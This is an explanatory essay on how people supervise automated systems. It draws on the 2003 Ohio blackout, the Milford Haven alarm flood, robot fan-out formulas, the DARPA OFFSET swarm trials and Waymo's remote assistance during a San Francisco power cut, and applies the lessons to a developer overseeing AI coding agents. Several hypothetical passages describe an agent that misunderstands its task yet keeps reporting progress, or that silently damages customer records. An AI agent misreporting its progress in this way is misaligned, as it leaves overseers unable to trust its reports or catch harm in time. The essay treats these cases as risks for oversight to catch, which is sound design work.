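Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing its main lines. Harding-Chamberlin touched an overgrown tree and tripped at 15:05 while carrying only 44% of its rated load. The grid could no longer survive every possible single failure, so the 30-minute limit had started to run, but neither FirstEnergy nor MISO knew this. Hanna-Juniper touched a tree and tripped at 15:32. Star-South Canton, which had already tripped and reconnected twice that afternoon, tripped again at 15:41 and stayed out.

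The remaining power moved onto smaller lines, which overheated, sagged and failed, cutting off customers in and around Akron. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped, closing the last major route from eastern to northern Ohio. Power surged along other routes, where protective equipment treated the heavy flows as short circuits and disconnected more lines. Within about seven minutes more than 500 generating units had stopped. People could not have halted the cascade once it had started.

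### No alarms and no trouble look the same

FirstEnergy's operators could not tell from their screens whether the grid was healthy or the alarm system had failed, because a healthy grid produces few alarms and a broken alarm system produces none. Their system also had no alarm to warn them of that failure. Bainbridge had raised this problem 20 years earlier by asking who would notice when an alarm stopped working.

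The operators had other signs of trouble. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew straight lines at the last value received. Investigators found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat charts. The control room also lacked a map board, a wall diagram of the main lines and plants that many other control rooms had.

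Most of the data was still available. FirstEnergy's computers went on collecting accurate readings and sending them to MISO and AEP. If the operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have slowly searched their screens by hand for tripped lines. Losing the alarms made their work harder, but not knowing about the failure did more damage because they had no reason to search.

One operator may have known about the alarm failure for about 90 minutes while colleagues a few steps away did not. That operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, while the log at another desk first mentions it at 15:45. The Task Force could not establish whether the earlier entry was written at the time. The alarms had also failed before, and one employee told investigators that the failure was no surprise. Operators who knew this history had reason to check the alarm system when no alarms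 sounded for a long time.

### How operators explained away the phone calls

At 14:32 AEP called FirstEnergy to say that the Star-South Canton line had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the equipment at its end, and the FirstEnergy operator repeated that there had been no alarm and so there was no problem. AEP's staff then began to doubt themselves, treated the record from their equipment as a fluke, and looked for a fault in it.

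Calls came faster from 15:35. Two power plants, one of them nuclear, reported electrical disturbances, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened near the nuclear plant. A FirstEnergy operator thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating, and a few minutes later the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. When PJM called at 15:56 about an overload on Sammis-Star, FirstEnergy's staff still believed that the trouble was outside their own grid and that AEP had lost something important.

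The operators treated the absence of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong. This would have been reasonable for a single odd report, since alarms are usually more reliable than a stranger's impression over the phone. But each call described events that should have set off alarms, so it was also evidence that the alarms were broken, and several people in different places were unlikely to be wrong in the same way at once.

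True reports can also contain errors that make them easy to dismiss. A tree-trimming crew saw the tree contact that tripped the Hanna-Juniper line, but when they reported it at 15:45, they named a different line nearby. The operator could see power flowing on that line, so the report only added to the confusion.

The operators rarely shared what they heard. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. FirstEnergy had no systematic briefing at shift changes like the one air traffic controllers use. Each operator could therefore dismiss one or two strange calls without learning how many there had been. FirstEnergy also gave its operators little practice with emergencies.

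### What the neighbours could not see

Other organisations knew things that FirstEnergy did not, but none had complete information. At 15:35 AEP saw that the Star-South Canton line was overloaded and asked PJM to arrange cuts in power sales across the region. AEP did not know that the Hanna-Juniper line had tripped three minutes earlier, and its contingency analysis had covered too few of FirstEnergy's lines to predict the overload. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, but Star-South Canton stayed in service for only six more minutes. The investigators calculated that the cuts would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers.

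At 15:36, MISO called FirstEnergy about an overload that would occur if the Hanna-Juniper line failed. The line had already failed four minutes earlier. MISO had received signals about switches opening on FirstEnergy's grid, but its operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to. They did not learn that the Harding-Chamberlin line had tripped until that evening. MISO had the data for level 1 awareness, but its display did not turn that data into the understanding required for level 2.

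The organisations also used different limits for the same power line. FirstEnergy rated Sammis-Star at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO, PJM and AEP used an emergency limit of 1,076. A flow of 1,200 would have been within FirstEnergy's limit but an emergency for the other three. A shared display would not have resolved this unless they had also agreed on the limits.

### The findings and the rules that followed

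Inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy was one of four groups of causes that the Task Force identified. The others were FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its grid's weaknesses, its failure to control trees, and the coordinators' failure to provide effective help. An accident report that cites lost awareness is open to the charge of circularity, but this one is on firmer ground. The recorded calls show what the operators believed before the cascade, and the report traces those beliefs to particular gaps:

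- no routine use of contingency analysis
- no procedure for keeping operators informed about the state of their tools
- poor communication between operators and computer staff
- no effective test of the tools after repairs
- no backup display

Better awareness might not have prevented the blackout. In the investigators' simulation, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total, before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have stopped the cascade. But the report also warns that by 15:46 even a large cut might have come too late. The operators also needed the means and authority to act on what they knew. FirstEnergy had few switches for cutting off customers remotely and no automatic scheme for doing so, and its operators had never practised for such an emergency.

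The 46 recommendations called for tools and training to help operators monitor the health of their computers, and agreed ways for computer staff to tell them about faults. Organisations were to share news of unplanned failures within about 15 minutes. Another recommendation would protect operators from liability or retaliation if they cut power to customers under approved guidelines, since someone who expects punishment for a false alarm may wait too long to act.

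The most important recommendation was to make reliability rules compulsory, because the industry's own rules had been voluntary. The two governments extended the task force's mandate by a year to see its recommendations carried out, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004), an official announcement. The US Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the first compulsory standards took effect in 2007. A specific rule about silent alarm failures took until 2018, when US grid operators were first required to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails.

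### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

Too many alarms can leave operators as badly informed as none. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and operators spent about five hours trying to keep one unit running. The outlet valve on a processing vessel was closed, but the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled with liquid and overflowed into the pipework leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

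The official inquiry by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. This was an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The alarms' priority levels were little help because the system presented 87% of its alarms as high priority.

The screens did not make up for this. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the case, lists the lack of a process overview among the failings, along with the excessive number of alarms. The operators needed to notice that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. A simple comparison of the two flows, which no number of separate alarms would have provided, could have shown this hours earlier, even with the valve's position displayed wrongly.

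### Limits on alarms

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published guidance known as EEMUA 191. It includes rough limits on how many alarms one operator can handle:

| Situation | Alarms for one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than one in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | One in 5 minutes | Manageable |
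| Normal running | One in 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| Normal running | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive; operators are likely to give up on the alarms |

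Even with the alarms split equally, each of the two operators at Milford Haven would have had about 125 in ten minutes. The American standard ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, sets similar targets and treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. These are industry rules of thumb, not thresholds at which experiments found a sudden drop in performance. The reasoning is that if an operator needs five minutes to understand an alarm, act and check the result, 12 alarms an hour leave no time for anything else.

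Engineers also measure the worst periods, because averages can mislead. A plant with 100 alarms in a day has one every 14 minutes on average, which looks comfortable even if all 100 arrive in the ten minutes when the operator most needs help.

Engineers do most of the work of meeting these limits before anything goes wrong, by reviewing each alarm and asking what the operator should do about it. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must signal something abnormal that needs a timely response, so a message that requires no action belongs in a log. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven Incident Summary 24 Jul 94* likewise calls for a documented response to each alarm and no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor.

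Engineers then rank the remaining alarms by how bad the consequences would be and how soon the operator must act. A common target is about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, so that a high-priority alarm stands out.

Grouping puts alarms with the same cause together. When a pump stops, for example, the flow, pressure and level downstream may all fall, and the display can list those three alarms under a single entry for the pump. Suppression hides alarms that are irrelevant in the current state of the plant, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that someone has deliberately switched off. Operators can also shelve a faulty alarm, which silences it for a limited time. To keep an alarm from repeating when a reading hovers around its limit, engineers can set it to start at 90 degrees, for example, but clear only when the temperature falls to 88.

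Suppressing alarms also creates a risk, because a hidden alarm looks the same as no alarm. Well-run plants therefore keep a visible list of suppressed alarms, and shelved alarms return automatically after a set time.

### A dead log feed and fifty warnings

Suppose the developer with five agents watches them on one screen, which a small program updates by copying messages from the agents' logs. At 14:14 the program stops. The database agent's row still reads "copying customer records, no errors", which was true when the program stopped. The agent keeps running and starts damaging the records. When a colleague says that customers can't log in, the developer glances at the row, sees "no errors" and suggests checking the network.

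The display should show how old each message is and mark a row as "unknown" when the messages stop. A regular test message, or heartbeat, can check the path from the agent to the screen, and a separate program can raise the alarm if the heartbeat doesn't arrive. After a repair, the developer should trigger a harmless warning and see whether it appears, a check that FirstEnergy's computer staff left out.

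A heartbeat shows only that an agent is running, and an agent that repeated the same useless step for an hour would still send one. Silence is also harder to interpret than in a power grid, because an agent may be quiet for 20 minutes while it waits for a long set of tests. The row therefore needs to show what the agent is waiting for and when it last completed a step. If the feed fails, the developer can usually pause all the agents until it is back, which the grid operators could not do with the grid.

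For the opposite failure, suppose the library agent replaces the payment library and 49 tests fail within a minute, each producing a red warning. The fiftieth warning comes from the database agent, whose backup of the customer records has failed just before the agent is due to delete the old copies. This warning looks like the others, and the developer, who already knows the payment tests are failing, clears the whole list.

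Grouping would reduce the 49 test failures to one entry under the library change, and ranking would put the failed backup above it, because a lost customer record is harder to restore than a broken test is to fix. But the grouping software must not rely on timing alone, or it could put the backup warning in the same group. The agents should not set priorities by themselves either, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge how serious a warning is.

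The plant limits are only a starting point for such a screen. The manageable rate could be lower for agents, because understanding one agent's warning may mean reading its recent work, which can take longer than checking a pump. A limit that counts only warnings would also understate the load on the developer, who has to handle requests for help and permission too. Requests for help can surge when one event stops a whole fleet, and answering many permission requests can lead to approval fatigue, where the developer stops examining them.

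## One operator and many unmanned vehicles

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University proposed a formula for how many robots one person can handle. Others adopted it as a general guide, but later experiments suggested that it overestimated this number, mainly because operators failed to notice robots that needed help. In military field exercises since then, one commander has controlled about a hundred robots by directing them in groups.

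### The fan-out formula

The formula depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person must attend to it before leaving it alone again. A remote-controlled toy car has a neglect time of about a second because it soon hits something, while a robot that navigates a building on its own may have a neglect time of several minutes. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* used neglect time as its measure of a robot's autonomy.

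Each robot works alone for the neglect time (NT) and then needs the operator for the interaction time (IT), after which the cycle repeats. It therefore takes up this share of the operator's attention:

IT / (NT + IT)

The operator can spend the rest on other robots. Fan-out (FO) is the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work. If all the robots have the same two times, fan-out is the number of these shares that fit into the operator's whole attention:

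FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The 1 is the robot the operator is dealing with, and NT / IT is the number that can work alone in the meantime.

Suppose each drone in a fleet can fly for 12 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 3 minutes. Each drone takes up 3 of every 15 minutes of the operator's time, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 12 / 3 + 1, or 5. The operator helps drone A from minute 0 to minute 3, then B, C, D and E in turn, and finishes with E at minute 15, just as A needs help again.

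Engineers can raise fan-out by making the drones either more independent or quicker to deal with. Fan-out rises to 9 if either the neglect time doubles to 24 minutes or the interaction time halves to a minute and a half. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance, a robot's ability to keep working while nobody attends to it, to study how autonomy and interface design affect how well a person can manage several robots.

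Interaction time is hard to measure directly because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots people could run and how long each robot stayed active, then used their version of the equation to calculate interaction effort.

### Time that vehicles spend waiting

With five drones, the operator in the example has no spare time. If drone C takes five minutes instead of three, each of the other four has to wait two minutes for its next turn. Operators also perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time, according to several studies cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008). Four drones would keep this operator busy for 80% of the time and three for 60%, so three may be a more realistic number even if nothing goes wrong.

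Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula to include waiting time (WT):

WT = Σ WTQᵢ (i = 1 to X) + Σ WTSAⱼ (j = 1 to Y)

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WTQ is the time a vehicle waits in a queue while the operator helps another one. WTSA is the time it waits because the operator has lost situational awareness and has not noticed that it needs help. X and Y are the numbers of these two kinds of wait, respectively. IT already includes the time a vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do and gives the command.

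If each interaction in the example follows a 3-minute wait, fan-out falls from 5 to 12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3, the same as if the interaction time had doubled.

The formula treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable when the operator is idle and has missed the problem, but during a queue the operator is busy with another vehicle, and the formula already includes that work. Suppose the three minutes in the example are all queueing. Each drone then needs the operator for only three minutes of its 18-minute cycle, so one person could serve six drones, each waiting a sixth of the time. Whether the right answer is three or six depends on how much harm could come to a drone while it waits. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction of the exact number.

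Their waiting times come from an experiment in which each of 12 people supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Nine of the 12 had flying experience, and all trained for at least 90 minutes. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves, and the operator revised the plans after unexpected events. Each person worked one half-hour session with seven such events and another with 13. The software came in four versions, and three people used each one:

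- a text table of the schedule
- the same schedule as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with busy periods highlighted and changes recommended
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waits due to interaction and 35 seconds for waits in queues. Typically, an operator forgot to arm and fire, which left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a danger area.

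When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest fall came with automatic firing, so operators overlooked aircraft even when the software did much of the work. Operators who received recommendations left aircraft waiting while they spent too long trying to perfect the schedule, and following one recommendation sometimes created another conflict. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even four aircraft. In the FAA's experiment with automated tools, data controllers similarly looked at the tool instead of the radar display when traffic was heavy.

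Three people per version are too few to rank the four designs reliably. The experiment also used inactivity as a sign of lost awareness, counting time as WTSA when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing. This would include operators who had seen the problem and were still thinking about it, and miss those who were unaware of it but busy with another aircraft. Freeze-probe questions could have distinguished these cases. WTSA is closer than such questions to what Dekker and Hollnagel recommended, since it records what people did, but "unattended time" would be a more accurate name.

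### Why AI agents do not fit the formula

Both versions of the formula apply to identical vehicles with independent tasks. The five agents working on the online shop have different tasks, so the developer would have to add up their separate shares of attention. With invented but plausible times, the sum might look like this:

| Agent's task | Minutes working alone | Minutes of the developer's time | Share of attention |
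|---|---|---|---|
| Payment bug | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Customer database | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Tests | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Code libraries | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Slow search page | 18 | 6 | 25% |
| **Total** | | | **98%** |

The developer is already well above the 70% mark and has no room for a sixth agent. Stopping work on the payment bug would bring the total down to 65%, whereas stopping the test agent would hardly reduce it. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of the load, which depends heavily on which agents are running.

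The agents also affect each other. The switch to a new payment library shortens the time that the agent on the payment bug can work unattended. The developer then has to think about both agents together, which takes longer than dealing with each in turn.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows an agent's neglect time in advance. An operator can see on a map that a drone has left its route, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep reporting progress. Suppose a developer expects an agent to work well alone for 40 minutes and needs 5 minutes to deal with it. The simple formula gives a fan-out of 9. If the agent actually goes wrong after 4 minutes and the developer finds out at minute 40, the 36 minutes in between count as waiting time. The revised formula then gives 4 / (5 + 36) + 1, or about 1.1, so the developer would feel able to run nine agents but get useful work from only about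 one.

Longer neglect times may not raise fan-out much. Cummings and Mitchell expected more autonomous vehicles to need less interaction, but a coding agent that works alone for longer usually leaves more changes to check. If every four minutes of an agent's work take one minute to review, an agent that runs for 12 minutes needs 3 minutes of review and one that runs for two hours needs 30, so the fan-out is 5 in both cases. Under that assumption, only faster or less thorough review would let one person oversee more agents.

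*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that fan-out also leaves out false alarms. If each drone in the first example also raised one false alarm per cycle, and each alarm took the operator a minute, the drone would need 4 minutes of the operator's time in every 15 instead of 3. The fan-out would fall from 5 to 3.75, so the operator could handle only three drones.

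Switching between machines takes time too. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that operators used part of each interaction to regain a correct mental model of the vehicle, but their software recorded only mouse movements and clicks, so they could not measure that part separately. Regaining a mental model may take much longer with a coding agent, because the developer has to recall what the agent was asked to do and read what it has done since.

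When an agent has stopped to ask a question, waiting for an answer usually only delays its work. An agent that needs correction and keeps going is more dangerous, because the damage can grow until somebody notices.

### Directing groups with plays

Experiments in which people handled drones individually usually involved only a few. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled between one and 12 aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft could do alone. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, participants monitored and refuelled simulated drones that flew in straight lines across a screen. Their performance dropped sharply when the number of drones rose from three to five, and again when it rose from five to seven.

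Supervising several drones is difficult partly because the drones interact. Three drones make three pairs in which one drone might get in the other's way, and six make 15. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones relatively manageable and more than six harder. The software let them group drones into teams and manage each team's behaviour instead of each drone's, so it handled some of the interactions for them.

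The US military's research agency, DARPA, took this idea much further in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the last of its six field exercises, held in November 2021 in a mock town at the US Army's Fort Campbell. Their team's swarm had small, inexpensive drones and wheeled ground robots carrying different cameras and other equipment. Printed tags around the town stood for people, explosives and pieces of intelligence. Some tags had radio beacons that could "neutralise" a robot, which could then do nothing useful until a simulated medic revived it. The commander had to gather intelligence, locate a target and secure it.

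Julie Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who chooses a rehearsed play and makes small adjustments to it, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. In OFFSET, a play might be to survey the outside of a building:

1. The commander picks the building and the play from a menu.
2. Software chooses nearby drones with the right cameras.
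3. Each drone plans its own route and avoids obstacles.
4. Drones with low batteries swap places with fresh ones.
5. The commander sees the play as one item on a list, and a voice announces if it fails.

The commander could also name particular robots or a labelled group, but this took longer. Before each mission, the team combined plays into a multi-phase plan, and the commander started each phase with a signal. A virtual-reality headset showed the town as a model on a table, with robots on the same play in the same colour. Pointing at a robot showed its battery level, equipment, current task and connection. Separate panels listed the active plays and the known hazards, and the display normally hid less relevant finds.

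When a commander uses plays, fan-out counts plays instead of individual robots. If each play uses ten robots and needs three minutes of attention in every 15, one commander can run five plays with 50 robots. The commander only has to keep track of the five plays, provided that the robots in each group can solve their own problems. If they can't, the commander has to deal with far too many individual robots.

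The headline figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On 16 November, the commander had 91 physical robots and launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated robots, which never got stuck, and the commander deployed 103 different robots in total, though not all at once. The largest shift had 140 physical robots and 50 simulated ones, but two commanders shared it and deployed 110 between them.

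For the developer, a play might be "update this library in all ten services", with one agent for each service and a shared set of tests. This would suit agents doing the same work on separate code better than the five agents on the online shop, which are not interchangeable. Any drone with a forward-facing camera can survey a wall, whereas the test agent cannot take over a half-finished database move without learning what the database agent has done.

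### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload using a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone that recorded speech, and a meter that measured noise. Neural networks trained in an earlier study on people supervising a single simulated aircraft turned these measurements into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The headset could not track the commanders' eyes, so for visual workload the researchers used an average value from an existing model. They combined these values into a single score every five seconds and counted 60 or more as overload.

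Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 scores reached that threshold, or about 3%. That amounts to roughly half an hour in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest unbroken spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. More than half of the overload scores came from two shifts, both with the same commander. The main peaks in those shifts had these causes:

| Time | Workload score | What the commander was doing |
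|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:07 | 70, the highest of all | Finding out which robots were still blocked near the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished or been neutralised |
| 16 November, 10:43 to 10:46 | Above 60 for 3 min 35 s | Working out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries |
| 17 November, 12:44 to 12:48 | Above 60 for 4 min 15 s, the longest spell | Creating plays and trying to issue them while the system kept failing |
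| 17 November, 13:46 to 13:47 | Above 60 at times | Checking whether unresponsive ground robots had orders, while talking to the team leader |

During three of these four peaks, the commander was trying to find out what the robots were doing, so the number of robots was only part of the problem. A large group was manageable while it followed the plan, but it took a lot of effort to answer a question such as "did these come back because they finished or because they were hit?"

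Outside pressure made overload more common. Important visitors watched the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when 16% of the scores were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards. Commanders usually gave blocked robots time to find a way round each other, but with the visitors watching, this commander stepped in early and created new plays to get the robots moving.

The commanders also described how plays could fail. The software choosing robots for a play did not distinguish real robots from simulated ones. When people were working near the launch area, a commander sometimes had to select simulated drones by hand, knowing that picking a real one by mistake could endanger those people. Both commanders found selecting individual robots added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything else.

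On another occasion, position reports fell at least half a minute behind. "We were flying blind," the commander said. This commander knew the display was out of date, unlike the grid operators in Ohio, but kept sending out robots.

The workload scores are uncertain. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, so the algorithm sometimes reported heavy physical work from a commander who was barely moving. This happened during the spell at 10:43 on 16 November, so that spell may have been partly stress or fatigue. The fixed value for visual workload creates the opposite problem, because the scores could not rise when a commander had more to look at, and work in a headset is highly visual. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, usually lower than the estimates. At 10:43, the commander's ratings came to 39, while the estimate was 61.

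### What the commanders knew about their robots

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, because the commanders completed their missions and their workload was usually within the normal range. This is good evidence that one expert can direct a swarm of this size through plays. But both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. They also relied on other people to change batteries, watch for danger, keep the network running and revive neutralised drones.

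The exercise did not test the commanders' situational awareness, for example by blanking the headset and asking which robots had been neutralised or which buildings still needed surveying. Mission success doesn't show that the commanders had this awareness, because a swarm has spare robots. If one drone drops out while surveying a building, another can finish the job without the commander knowing. This is a strength when robots are interchangeable and the only loss is the machine. But mission success would be a poor reason for confidence in the oversight of a fleet of coding agents, where the harm from one agent deleting the wrong records can outweigh the successes of all the others.

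A normal workload score does not fill the gap either, because it cannot show how much a particular commander knows, especially when there are only two commanders. Endsley and colleagues had people operate unmanned vehicles on a space station inspection task and measured their workload by self-rating and by performance on a secondary task, a small extra job that people do less well when the main one takes up their attention. Overall, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but most individuals did not fit this pattern neatly. Awareness was linked to only one of the workload measures in half of the participants, to neither in 30%, and to both in about a fifth.

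On the shift with two commanders, one directed the swarm in the west of the town and the other in the east, much as air traffic controllers divide airspace into sectors. Neither could see what plays the other was preparing. One commander found the work easier and trusted the other to coordinate near the border, but the other found it harder, partly because it was not always clear whose orders had caused what happened near the middle of town.

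The study by Wattearachchi and colleagues comes closer to testing awareness of a swarm, although on a much smaller scale. Each of the 31 participants guided 20 simulated robots through six five-minute tasks. Hazards appeared at scattered points, moved across the map or spread outwards like a fire. Each task stopped twice for 14 freeze-probe (SAGAT) questions and ended with a self-rating (SART). The main performance measure was the distance between the target and the centre of the group of robots still working, with smaller distances being better.

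In the second round of tasks, the freeze-probe scores had a correlation of −0.61 with this distance, meaning that people who knew more about the situation tended to get their robots closer to the target. The self-ratings did not correlate significantly with it, so feeling well informed was not a useful guide to performance. The researchers report a correlation of −0.51 between the freeze-probe scores and the self-ratings but describe it as positive, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

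The three levels of awareness differed in how well they predicted performance:

| Freeze-probe questions | Correlation with distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | −0.64 (−0.57 in a second analysis) |
| Level 2, comprehension | −0.32 |
| Level 3, projection | −0.60 |

Perception may have mattered because operators needed to know the positions of the robots and the target to push the robots the right way. Comprehension may have mattered less because the robots could search for the target without help. With spreading hazards, the level 3 correlation was −0.63, which makes sense because an operator had to mark areas before the danger reached them.

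These correlations probably look stronger than they should. The researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it contained more significant correlations. They also chose the distance measure partly because it was related to awareness, then used it as evidence that awareness is related to performance. The measure also leaves out robots that hazards had disabled. Operators were supposed to prevent such losses, but one who lost half the swarm could still score well if the rest reached the target.

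Practice did not help in every task. Between the two rounds, the median distance fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres with scattered hazards but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres with moving ones. Skill with an interface may therefore not carry over to a situation that changes differently.

Errors in the online shop can spread much as hazards do. If the database agent damages some customer records, the test agent may copy them into its test data, and the agent working on the payment bug may then change correct code to fit the wrong data. A developer who sees only the database agent's error can fix the records, but to stop the other two agents in time, the developer has to foresee where the bad data will go next.

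## Remote staff for robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Unlike the swarm commanders, who gave orders to their robots, the people who help Waymo's driverless taxis wait for a car to request help. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, had about 43 cars for each assistant on duty in early 2026, far more than the handful of drones that one operator could manage in experiments. This usually works because few cars need help at the same moment. On 20 December 2025, however, a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of cars needing help for the same reason.

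### How a car asks for help

A Waymo car steers, brakes and avoids collisions on its own. When its software is uncertain about something, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who can see the car's camera views and a map. The question might be whether the last passenger left a mess, whether it is safe to cross a junction, or how to get round an obstacle. The answer is advice that the car can reject. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), an exchange typically lasts seconds, and the cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. After an exchange, the assistant returns to a general pool to await a request from another car.

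Assistants do not watch any particular car or group of cars. Waymo stresses this to show that its cars drive themselves, but it also means that an assistant lacks the lasting picture of traffic that an air traffic controller has of a sector. Zoox, a competitor, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Half of the assistants are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines. The ratio of about 43 cars per assistant is only a rough guide to their workload, because some cars are parked or charging and some of the 70 assistants belong to a team that deals with collisions and the police. The ratio also doesn't show how often the cars send requests for help.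 All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars by October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio of assistants to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer assistants per car than that, because its cars have been making fewer requests per mile.

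### 20 December by the clock

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The times in this table come from a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026) and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First reports of dark traffic lights, which Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at a burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
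| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for help rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

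Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting at junctions.

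Waymo had 829 cars driving in the affected area between noon and 23:00, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. After more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining 60 or so cases somebody had to fetch it.

The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though its staff were too busy to record every incident. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation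 authority. The dispatchers struggled to reach anyone at Waymo, unlike the callers in Ohio, who reported the trouble to grid operators and were dismissed.

### Why a staff that is large enough can suddenly be too small

The number of assistants needed depends on how many cars there are, how often each one asks, and how long an answer takes:

people needed = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

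Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them would keep an average of 25 people busy, so a staff of 70 seems ample. If the cars ask independently, about 50 requests arrive each minute, and chance alone would rarely push that above 70. A staff of 70 can answer 140 a minute.

If a power cut makes every car request help five times an hour, the work requires 125 people. The 70 on duty can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but 15,000 arrive, so the backlog at first grows by 110 a minute. It levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, about 1,300 of the 3,000 cars are stopped, each waiting about nine minutes for a 30-second answer.

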